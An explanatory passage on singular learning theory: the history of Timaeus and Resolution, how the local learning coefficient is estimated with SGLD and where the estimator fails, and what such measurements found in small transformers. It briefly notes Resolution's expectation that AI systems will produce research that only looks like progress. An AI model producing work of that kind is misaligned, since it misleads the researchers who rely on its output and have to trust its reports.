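In early 2025, Timaeus decided that it had tested the basic science and scaled up its methods enough to turn to safety. It had grown from four people and an initial budget of $145,000 to eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. It planned to do further mathematics on models simple enough to analyze exactly, and to take measurements on models with tens or possibly hundreds of billions of parameters. It also had two projects with UK AISI. In one, they studied whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorized the answers to a test from one that had learned to solve the problems. In the other, they used SLT to study how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal its weights.

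Timaeus said in a funding update that it moved straight to the project on memorization because donors had not fully funded its earlier proposal. It had hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. In his talk later that year, Hoogland described new interpretability tools and a simple attempt to remove a feature by changing the training data, but he did not report any such improvement. The work then broadened to reinforcement learning with a January 2026 paper, listed on Timaeus's *Latest News* page, that studies the geometry of regret.

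The largest change came in June 2026, when Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden joined researchers from UK AISI to found an organization called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. The founders wrote in *Sequent scale and automation* that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They added that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that small groups would struggle to have an effect in time. The founders planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of the research.

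The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July. The funder's chief executive called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of that amount, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had almost 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

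The commitment to combining theory with experiment continued after the merger, with a new purpose. Resolution expects AI systems to produce a lot of research that only looks like progress, and it wants to use both proofs and experiments to filter out the mistakes. Its proofs will be about simplified models, so further tests could always add confidence.

SLT now has a smaller place in the founders' plans. They write that it might identify the "knobs" that control a model's behavior but cannot determine how to set them. To choose the settings, they look to scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They are also interested in agent foundations, the field of Kosoy's program, and expect that some of its ideas could be applied to existing language models before the field reaches its long-term goals.

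## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Mathematicians know the exact value of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for only a few kinds of network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimate it for almost any trained network with much the same calculations used in training.

### Complexity as a rate of shrinking volume

Suppose training ends at weights *w*₀ where the loss has a local minimum, so no small change to the weights lowers it. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at *w*₀. These weights fill a volume *V*(ε), which shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. For small ε,

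*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the whole number *m* is its multiplicity, and *c* is a constant. When *m* is 1, the logarithm drops out. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings of the weights still meet a strict tolerance.

Four simple loss functions show where the exponent comes from. Each has a minimum of zero at the origin.

- *w*²: the loss is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With *d* parameters and a loss of *w*₁² + … + *w*_d², the region is a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(*d*/2). Each quadratic direction therefore adds 1/2.
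- *w*⁴: this function is flatter near zero. The interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- (*u* + *v*)²: there are two parameters, but only their sum matters. If both lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a strip along the line *v* = −*u* with an area of about 4ε^(1/2). Again λ = 1/2, as if there were only one parameter.
- (*uv*)²: the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the minima form a cross. In the same square, the low-loss area is 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes *m* = 2.

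At ε = 0.0001 the strip has an area of about 0.04 and the cross about 0.22, so multiplicity can matter in practice even though λ matters more in the limit. If the correct output is always zero, a network that multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v* has a loss proportional to (*uv*)², so crosses like this occur even in very small networks.

*Patterning* defines the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved. For *w*², halving the tolerance shortens the interval to 71 percent of its length, so specifying *w* takes half a bit more.

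If the loss were quadratic in every direction, a network with a million weights would have an LLC of 500,000. Redundant weights lower the LLC, so twice the LLC acts as an effective number of parameters.

Older measures of how flat a minimum is mostly use its curvature. In the quadratic case, the LLC does not depend on curvature. Changing *w*² to 100*w*² makes the interval ten times shorter at every tolerance but leaves the exponent at 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates affects the LLC. This matters for networks because rescaling the weights around a rectified linear unit can change the curvature without changing what the network does.

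A solution with a low LLC is simple relative to a particular model, but it may not be simple in other senses. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter between 0 and 1, whose output is *w*⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − *w*⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16, so by this measure the table is simpler. They suspect that real networks are less prone to this mismatch, because their weights work more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they leave the question open.

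For more complicated losses, mathematicians use a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It implies that some change of coordinates turns the excess loss into a product of powers, *u*₁^(2*k*₁) · *u*₂^(2*k*₂) · …. This change multiplies small volumes by a factor that behaves like |*u*₁^*h*₁ · *u*₂^*h*₂ · …|. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (*h* + 1)/(2*k*), and the multiplicity *m* is the largest number of coordinates that attain it at the same point. For (*uv*)², both coordinates have *k* = 1 and *h* = 0, so the learning coefficient is 1/2 and *m* = 2.

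Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a harder case, (*ab* + *c*)² + *a*²*b*⁴, which comes from a small neural network. He needs four overlapping sets of coordinates to show that λ = 3/4, half the value for an ordinary model with three parameters. The method also requires an exact formula for the excess loss, which depends on the true distribution of the data, and nobody has such a formula for language or images.

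### How the posterior trades loss against complexity

SLT cares about volume because the Bayesian posterior does. The posterior probability of a region around *w*₀ depends on its free energy,

*F* = −log ∫ exp(−*n* · *L*ₙ(*w*)) · prior(*w*) d*w*,

where *L*ₙ is the average loss on *n* data points and the integral runs over the region. A region with lower free energy has a higher probability. Watanabe's central result is that, for large *n*,

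*F* ≈ *n* · *L*ₙ(*w*₀) + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*,

with an error that stays bounded in probability.

With *n* data points, the posterior can hardly distinguish between weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/*n*, so the region contributes a volume of roughly *V*(1/*n*). If *m* = 1, this volume is proportional to *n*^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the λ log *n* term.

Suppose a network could settle on a simple solution with a loss of 0.51 and an LLC of 10, or on a complex one with a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 50. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one is

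0.01*n* − 40 log *n*.

With 1,000 data points, this is 10 − 276 = −266, and the posterior overwhelmingly favors the simple solution. With 100,000 points, it is 1,000 − 461 = 539, and the posterior strongly favors the complex solution. The preference switches at about 42,600 points. If the two losses were exactly equal, the posterior would favor the simpler solution regardless of the amount of data.

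This switch is one of SLT's phase transitions, and it happens as the amount of data grows, not as training proceeds. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, which studies networks that memorize their training data and generalize only much later. Because the dataset is fixed, they use the LLC to identify which solution the posterior prefers and attribute the timing of the change to training dynamics.

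The free energy formula also depends on a technical condition that holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. If no setting does, the condition can fail for a singular model. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. Nonrealizability, the problem that IB was designed to address, may therefore leave a gap in the theory behind SLT measurements too.

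### From Watanabe's criterion to a local version

Nobody can calculate the free energy of a large network directly, because the integral runs over millions or billions of dimensions. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which statisticians adopted for choosing between models, approximates it. The formula for estimating the LLC follows almost immediately from the WBIC.

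The method uses a tempered posterior, in which a number β between 0 and 1 weakens the influence of the data:

prior(*w*) × exp(−*n*β · *L*ₙ(*w*)).

At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature, since a low value lets the weights wander further from the minimum. Write E_β for an average over this distribution. If *F*(β) is the free energy with *n*β in place of *n*, its derivative with respect to β is E_β[*n* · *L*ₙ]. The full free energy is therefore

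*F* = ∫ E_β[*n* · *L*ₙ] dβ, with β running from 0 to 1.

One could sample at many values of β and add up the results, but that would be expensive. Toru Imai gives the next step briefly in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019). By the mean value theorem, the integral equals the average at one particular β, so a single temperature would be enough. As *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) points out, finding that temperature is itself difficult. Watanabe's main contribution was to prove that it approaches 1/log *n* as the data accumulate. He therefore defined

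WBIC = E_β[*n* · *L*ₙ(*w*)], with β = 1/log *n*,

and proved that it is approximately *n* · *L*ₙ(*w*₀) + λ log *n*, like the free energy itself. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log *n* leaves λ. Watanabe noted that this makes it possible to estimate the learning coefficient without knowing the true distribution.

Most of the formula therefore existed a decade before alignment researchers adopted it. But Watanabe's average runs over the whole parameter space, so his λ describes an architecture together with a dataset, and equals the lowest value among all the best solutions. It cannot distinguish between two trained networks with the same architecture, or show how one network changes during training, which developmental interpretability requires. Sampling the whole posterior of a modern network would also be infeasible.

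Lau and colleagues replaced the prior with a Gaussian term that holds the weights near the trained solution. Their samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−*n*β · *L*ₙ(*w*) − (γ/2) · ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²),

where ‖*w* − *w*₀‖ is the distance from the trained weights and γ sets how strongly the Gaussian term pulls the weights back. The estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β · (E[*L*ₙ(*w*)] − *L*ₙ(*w*₀)).

The estimate of the local learning coefficient measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move near the solution. In a simple solution, many of these movements hardly affect the loss, so the estimate is low.

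For example, a million data points give β = 0.072 and *n*β = 72,382. If the trained network has a loss of 0.100 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.105, the estimate is 72,382 × 0.005, or about 362. An error of 0.001 in either loss would change it by about 72.

The step from the global to the local version is not fully proved. Lau and colleagues show that their average matches the free energy with the Gaussian term included. They conjecture that the coefficient in this free energy equals the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they do not know the exact conditions. They report that their experiments agree with the conjecture.

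### Checking the formula on a quadratic

The formula can be tested by hand on a loss of ½*aw*², where *a* is the curvature. The sampling distribution is then a bell curve around zero with variance 1/(*n*β*a* + γ), so

λ̂ = ½ · *n*β*a* / (*n*β*a* + γ).

If γ is much smaller than *n*β*a*, this is very close to 1/2, the correct value. With *d* independent directions, the contributions add up to *d*/2. The formula also works for *w*⁴, since without the Gaussian term, *n*β times the average of *w*⁴ is exactly 1/4.

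The quadratic also shows how γ affects the estimate. If γ equals *n*β*a*, the direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and if γ is much larger, it contributes almost nothing. The Gaussian term therefore acts as a soft threshold that leaves out directions whose curvature is well below γ/*n*β. Directions with no effect on the loss should contribute nothing anyway, but the threshold also leaves out directions with a small effect, and a network may have a great many of those.

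### Sampling with noisy gradients

What remains is to draw samples. Traditional samplers go through the entire dataset at every step, which is far too slow for a large network. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD starts at the trained weights and repeats the update

*w* ← *w* − (η/2) · [*n*β · ∇*L*_B(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*₀)] + √η · ξ.

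Here ∇*L*_B(*w*) is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and ξ is random noise, drawn anew at each step with variance 1 for each weight. The first term in the brackets pushes the weights toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward *w*₀, and the noise keeps them moving. Without the noise and the pull toward *w*₀, this would be an ordinary training step.

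The user has to choose several settings:

- The step size η determines how far the weights move at each step and how much noise they receive.
- The inverse temperature β determines how strongly the loss constrains the weights. Researchers often choose the product *n*β directly.
- The localization strength γ determines how far from the trained weights the samples can go.
- A larger batch gives more accurate gradients and losses but costs more.
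- The number of steps has to be large enough for the samples to settle down. The user discards the early ones, known as the burn-in, and averages the loss over the rest.

Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, and it already includes calculating the loss on the batch, so obtaining the loss values adds almost no computation. The total can still be large. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images. Each LLC estimate used 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048, so it processed 40 percent as many images as the training run. They repeated the estimate every 1,000 training steps, so the estimates together processed about 12 times as many images as the training run.

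### What the estimator needs

The estimator needs trained weights, a loss function, gradients of that loss, and data on which to evaluate it. Every deep learning laboratory already has these from training its networks. The user does not have to know the true distribution, find Hironaka's coordinates or understand how the network computes its answers.

Outside researchers with suitable data can do the same for any model with published weights. If the developers also publish snapshots from training, outsiders can follow the LLC over time.

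The LLC can be estimated with a loss other than prediction error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses regret to estimate it for reinforcement learning agents. The sampler can also be used to estimate susceptibilities, which come from averages over the same kind of samples.

### Where the estimator breaks

Lau and colleagues found in practice that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples do not spread far enough in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the calculation diverge. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates this error for *w*², where the correct value is 0.5. The expected estimate is 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that step size, and taking more samples does not remove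 the error.

Lau and colleagues suggest calculating how often a related sampler, which rejects some of its steps to correct numerical errors, would have accepted the steps taken. They aim for an average acceptance rate between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower rate means that the steps should be shorter. (Their appendix recommends longer steps in this case, apparently by mistake, since it also explains that a low rate is a sign of numerical error.) They also recommend plotting the loss during sampling. It should rise at first and then level off. If it is still rising when sampling ends, the estimate is too low.

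Choosing the localization strength γ involves a similar compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ so that the samples cover the whole minimum around the trained weights without reaching neighboring ones. If γ is too small, the samples may move to an area of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Too large a γ makes the samples reflect the Gaussian term more than the shape of the loss. When sampling goes wrong in this way, Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10, together with smaller steps and longer runs.

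Later work on larger models has used very different settings. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples around Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, using *n*β = 300 and γ = 50,000. By Watanabe's rule, an *n*β of 300 corresponds to a dataset of only about 2,300 examples. With these settings, a direction in the quadratic example would need a curvature of about 170 to count for half its proper value, compared with 0.000014 for a million data points and γ = 1. *Patterning in Practice* uses its samples to calculate susceptibilities, and networks of different sizes may need different settings. Even so, numbers obtained this way describe the loss at a chosen scale and may be far from the exponent that SLT defines in the limit.

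Multiplicity can keep an estimate away from the true coefficient even when the sampler works perfectly. Cai calculates that for (*uv*)², with *n*β = 10,000 and a weak Gaussian term, the exact average gives 0.43 instead of 0.5. The error shrinks only with the logarithm of *n*β, so by Cai's formula, getting within 0.01 of 0.5 with the same Gaussian term would take an *n*β of about 10⁴¹.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

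Researchers who follow a network through training have to apply the formula before training is finished, when the weights are usually on a slope. The samples then drift downhill, and their average loss can be lower than the loss at the starting point. A perfectly straight slope has no minimum whose complexity could be measured, but Cai shows that the formula still gives an estimate there, and that it is always negative. Its magnitude grows with the square of the steepness and also depends on the localization strength.

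Cai trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits and applied the estimator after every pass through the training data. After the first pass, the standard formula, which subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, gave an average of −3,161. With the same samples, subtracting the lowest average loss found during sampling gave 235, and subtracting the lowest loss found around the finished network gave 4,323.

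The choice of baseline also affected the trend. Between the 40th and the 100th pass, the standard estimate rose from 253 to 373, while the estimate based on the lowest sampled loss fell from 117 to 91. The networks could therefore appear to be growing more complex or less complex, depending on the baseline. This is a serious problem for developmental interpretability, at least early in training, when the slope is steep. It is less serious for finished networks, which should be close to a minimum.

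### Noise from small batches

SGLD uses random batches both to move the weights and to measure the loss. When researchers average the measured losses, the errors from individual batches tend to cancel out. Lau and colleagues also found that, on a small network, SGLD was just as accurate as a sampler that used the full dataset.

The noise is a bigger problem for an alternative formula that Imai proposed in 2019. In place of the average loss, it uses the variance:

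λ̂ = (*n*β)² · Var[*L*ₙ(*w*)].

This formula needs no baseline, since adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance. That makes it attractive for networks that are still training. But random differences between batches add to the variance, which the formula multiplies by the square of *n*β. In a test on *w*² with artificial noise, Cai obtained 6.83 instead of about 0.55, and almost all of the excess came from the noise.

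Cai corrects for this by measuring the loss on several independent batches without moving the weights. Differences between these measurements must come from the batches, so Cai can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it. In the test on *w*², this lowered the estimate to 0.58. In the digit networks, noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected value after the 40th pass. Between then and the 100th pass, the uncorrected value fell in all five networks while the corrected one rose.

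The correction removes noise only from the measurement of the loss. Noisy gradients can still move the samples to the wrong places, and the results still depend on the strength of localization. Cai tested only one small architecture and avoids calling the corrected values LLCs for networks that are still training. The experiment is nevertheless a good reason to check whether an apparent stage of development also appears when measured differently.

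### Checks against known values

The best test of the estimator is a network whose learning coefficient is known exactly. Deep linear networks are the most realistic large example, and Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. A single linear layer could compute the same function as the whole network, but the redundancy among the layers gives the loss a complicated shape.

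Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks at random, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They created artificial data from each network, ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and averaged over the last tenth of them. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values at every size. They remained accurate when the researchers first had to find a minimum by training, as they would with a real network.

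This is strong evidence that the formula and the sampler can work together at scale, but the conditions were favorable. The artificial data guaranteed that each network could represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues also had to adjust the settings for each range of sizes, and some runs diverged. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, whereas the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. Lau and colleagues do not expect the difference to be large in these networks.

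For most other networks nobody knows the true LLC, so researchers compare estimates made with the same settings. With ResNet18, Lau and colleagues kept the estimation settings fixed within each set of experiments and varied how they trained the network. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. The comparison would be unaffected by a constant error in the estimates, but not by an error that varied with the training method.

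Researchers have since used deep linear networks to choose better samplers. Ordinary SGLD uses the same step size for every weight. If that step size is small enough for the steepest directions, the samples move very slowly along the flat ones. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compared ordinary SGLD with a version that gives each weight its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients. The adapted version matched the known coefficients better. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also uses a sampler of this type. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for local samplers, includes one modeled on Adam, a popular training algorithm.

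Other researchers are trying to extend the list of known values beyond linear networks. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for small networks that square the input to each hidden unit. A network of this type with 10 inputs, 5 outputs and 3 hidden units has 45 weights, but its coefficient is generally 21 instead of 22.5 (half the number of weights), because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the network's output. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers a wider range of networks with one hidden layer, but mostly gives an upper limit instead of an exact value. The limit is still useful as a one-sided test, since an estimate well above it must be wrong.

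*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to language models by studying attention, the mechanism in transformers that determines which parts of the input are relevant to each other. An attention head contains two matrices, each with *d* rows and *k* columns, whose product determines where the head attends. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, which makes *k*² directions redundant. If the product has the highest possible rank, the coefficient is (2*dk* − *k*²)/2. With *d* = 64 and *k* = 8, this is 480, compared with 512 if no directions were redundant. The result assumes that all other parts of the network are fixed and that the correct answers come from a network of the same form, so it can be used to test estimators but does not give the LLC of a working language model.

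*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids SGLD and instead estimates the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behavior stays nearly the same. This method needs only a few samples, while SGLD may need many passes through the data. The method also works far from a minimum without a Gaussian term. But it measures the volume at a chosen tolerance for change in behavior, while the LLC describes how the volume changes as the tolerance shrinks.

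For large transformers, no exact value is available to compare the estimates with, and Ji and colleagues have raised doubts about where the samples go in a model with a billion parameters. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for an independent check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that, under ideal conditions, the length of a model description precise enough to encode *n* data points grows as λ log *n*, so a model with a lower LLC should be easier to compress. In language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the estimates generally tracked how much compression each model could withstand.

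## What SLT measurements found in trained networks

Researchers first compared SLT with actual training on a network simple enough to analyze exactly. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, which compresses several input features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. With two hidden dimensions, the solutions arrange the features like the corners of regular polygons, so the researchers could compare their measurements with theoretical values for particular solutions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that both Bayesian inference and ordinary training switched rapidly between arrangements in this model, and that the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did. This counts as a tested prediction, although only in a toy model. Nobody has a list of the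 possible solutions for a language model, so experiments on larger networks had to start with measurement.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers, which contained only attention heads, the parts that look up earlier words. The other had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Given example inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, it had to predict the output for a new input. Doing this well requires in-context learning, which means learning from the given examples without changing the weights.

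The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus where it briefly stopped changing. They treated each plateau as a boundary between two stages of development. Having divided up the training run in this way, they searched for changes in what the network did and how it worked. The language model went through five stages:

- In the first 900 steps, it learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow the current one.
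- Up to step 6,500, it began to use the position of each token and memorized common sequences of three or four.
- Up to step 8,500, some heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. The LLC fell during this stage.
- Up to step 17,000, induction heads formed in the second layer. Together with the previous-token heads, they make up a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" the next time it meets "Ada".
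- In the rest of the run, the researchers found no significant change.

The regression model also went through five stages. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict roughly zero, the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Over the next 280,000 steps it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of the weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, dropped to zero, and the LLC fell. Statistics based on the curvature of the loss did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

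The LLC curve alone determined the stage boundaries, so Hoogland and colleagues might have found no changes in behavior there. But they chose which behaviors to look for, and earlier research had already shown that two-layer models form induction circuits. They therefore measured the stages and described them afterwards rather than predicting them. Training runs with different random starting points divided into similar stages.

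The stages with a falling LLC are the hardest to interpret. In SLT's standard transition, the LLC rises as the network moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss. The mathematician in the 2024 discussion counted these stages as a successful prediction, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of them an open problem. They also leave it to future work to show that changes in the loss landscape cause changes in the network, and the 2025 journal version of their paper replaced "drives" in the preprint's title with "and".

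### One attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole model is a single number, so it cannot show which part of the model has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of a single attention head by sampling only the weights inside it and keeping all the others fixed. They also replaced the training data with another dataset, such as computer code, to measure how much of the head's complexity concerns that kind of data.

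These refined values do not add up to the LLC of the whole. For a loss of (*u* + *v*)², each parameter has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the coefficient for both together is also 1/2. Ji and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with an output of *a* + *b* − *ab*, where both parameters equal 1. Changing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each seems to have no effect, but changing both alters the output. A low value for one head therefore does not prove that the network could do without it.

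Wang and colleagues applied the method to the same kind of two-layer language model, with 16 heads. They sorted the heads by behavior into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads, which memorize common short sequences. Separately, a standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the two groupings matched. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs, and heads that had memorized more sequences ended with higher ones. The researchers say that this relationship was not obvious in advance, so it is an after-the-fact observation.

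They then predicted that, when measured on code, heads that had memorized sequences from ordinary prose would look less complex and induction heads would look more complex, since code constantly repeats variable names and bits of syntax. Both predictions were correct. Two induction heads with almost identical values on the ordinary training data also had different values on code, which suggested that one of them specialized in patterns typical of code. To check, the researchers removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

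This was stronger evidence than the LLC measurements alone, because a different method confirmed what they suggested. It was still a small test. The researchers judged the specialization partly by reading examples, and they stated their predictions in the same paper as the results, which is weaker evidence than publishing the predictions first. They could not check their estimates against true values, and they are more confident in the order of the heads than in the size of the estimates.

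The refined LLC also led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described before. They used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only the simpler sequences that such a model can learn. From the third stage of training, the LLC on this text fell for multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. The researchers had not expected this, and they took it as a sign that heads in the two layers had begun to cooperate on longer sequences. Other interpretability techniques supported this explanation.

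### Complexity and compression in larger models

Urdshals and colleagues scaled up from a few million parameters to 6.9 billion, comparing the LLC with compressibility in Pythia models. They allowed the loss to rise by a fixed amount and measured how far they could compress each model within that limit. Their methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones.

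In the proof of this link, models that fill a larger volume of parameter space have shorter descriptions because their parameters can be specified less precisely. With a million data points, increasing the LLC by 100 lengthens the description by about 2,000 bits, ignoring smaller terms.

As expected, models with a higher LLC tended to be less compressible. The relationship was especially close for quantization, where it was linear over a large part of training. The experiments tested a prediction about the direction of the effect, and they included the largest model on which the group has compared LLC estimates with an independent measure.

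The proof does not fully cover the experiment. It assumes independent data points and a model that can reproduce their distribution exactly, and its ideal code is not the one engineers use to quantize a network. The LLC and compressibility also both change during training, so some of their agreement could come from a shared trend. Ji and colleagues had the same problem with their measurements of Pythia-1B.

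### How a model would respond to different data

Researchers calculate susceptibilities from the same kind of samples as the LLC. Take a property φ of the model and one training example with loss ℓ. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ(*w*), ℓ(*w*) − *L*(*w*)],

where *L* is the average loss and the covariance is taken over weights that the sampler finds near the trained model. (This is the slope from the earlier formula divided by *n*β.)

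Suppose the sampler finds two equally likely settings of the weights. In the first, φ is 1 and the loss on the example is 0.2 above average. In the second, φ is 3 and the loss is 0.2 below average. The covariance is −0.2, so χ is 0.2. Giving the example a little more weight in training would make the second setting more likely, because its loss on that example is lower, and the expected value of φ would rise. Researchers can calculate this without retraining the model.

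Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 on the 3-million-parameter language model. They found that one of the main patterns in the susceptibilities connected repeated sequences in the text with the induction circuit. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied the method to the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M. They took 780,000 tokens with their preceding text from 13 sources, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. For each token, they calculated one susceptibility per attention head. The resulting list of numbers describes how the whole model responds to that token.

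Their theory treats the data as a mixture of patterns, each of which helps explain why certain tokens follow certain texts. Tokens that follow their texts for similar reasons should have similar lists of susceptibilities, even if the tokens themselves are different. The same token should have different lists when it has different functions.

Both expectations were correct in the examples that Gordon and colleagues examined. Asterisks for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks for italics, and parentheses that open a function call were separate from those that label list items. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. An algorithm that finds groups with many internal connections and few external ones identified 510 clusters, some of which formed sequences, such as the successive parts of an HTML tag.

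A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 percent of the examples. Nearly all the patterns concern grammar, punctuation, mathematics or code formatting. They are very different from the goals or deceptive plans that alignment researchers worry about, but a model this small would be unlikely to have those.

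The researchers also compared the clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for this kind of work. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) matched one of these features. The comparison is uneven because the features came from the larger Pythia-70M, as none were available for Pythia-14M, and because each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features at once. Gordon and colleagues regard the result as evidence that the two methods find similar structure, though without a one-to-one match.

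Unlike random groups of tokens, the clusters remained recognizable when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities with Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, new searches of the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models presumably respond to more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, or that the patterns overlap too much for simple clustering. The study is mostly measurement, since its theory predicted how tokens would group together but not which clusters would appear or how many.

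Researchers have also applied susceptibilities beyond language, to networks that learn from physical data, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026). CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the work.

### Choosing data to change a circuit

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet use susceptibilities to work backwards from a desired effect to a change in the data that could produce it. Many changes could produce the same effect, so they choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.

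Suppose three training examples have susceptibilities of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 for something the researchers want to reduce. Changing their weights from 1 to 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1 would reduce it. Lowering only the first weight, to 0.7, would have the same effect to a first approximation, but the sum of the squared changes would be 0.09 rather than 0.06. With more than one target, the method also accounts for how the targets are related.

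In the first experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens that seemed to promote the circuit. They then retrained the model with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random starting points for each setting. They predicted that a lower multiplier would delay or prevent the circuit and a higher one would make it form sooner.

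With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the model's susceptibilities to repeated sequences were about a tenth as large as normal. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. The normal models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

The experiment counts as an intervention, but its outcome is not very surprising. Many of the selected tokens were the second occurrence of a rare word or phrase, such as a biological term. A model that isn't rewarded in training for predicting repetitions is unlikely to learn to predict them, and one could guess this without SLT. The theory's contribution was an automatic way to find the tokens.

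The second experiment was a more demanding test because it used the LLC to choose between two solutions. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each type of parenthesis. Its answers on the omitted sequences show which method it learned.

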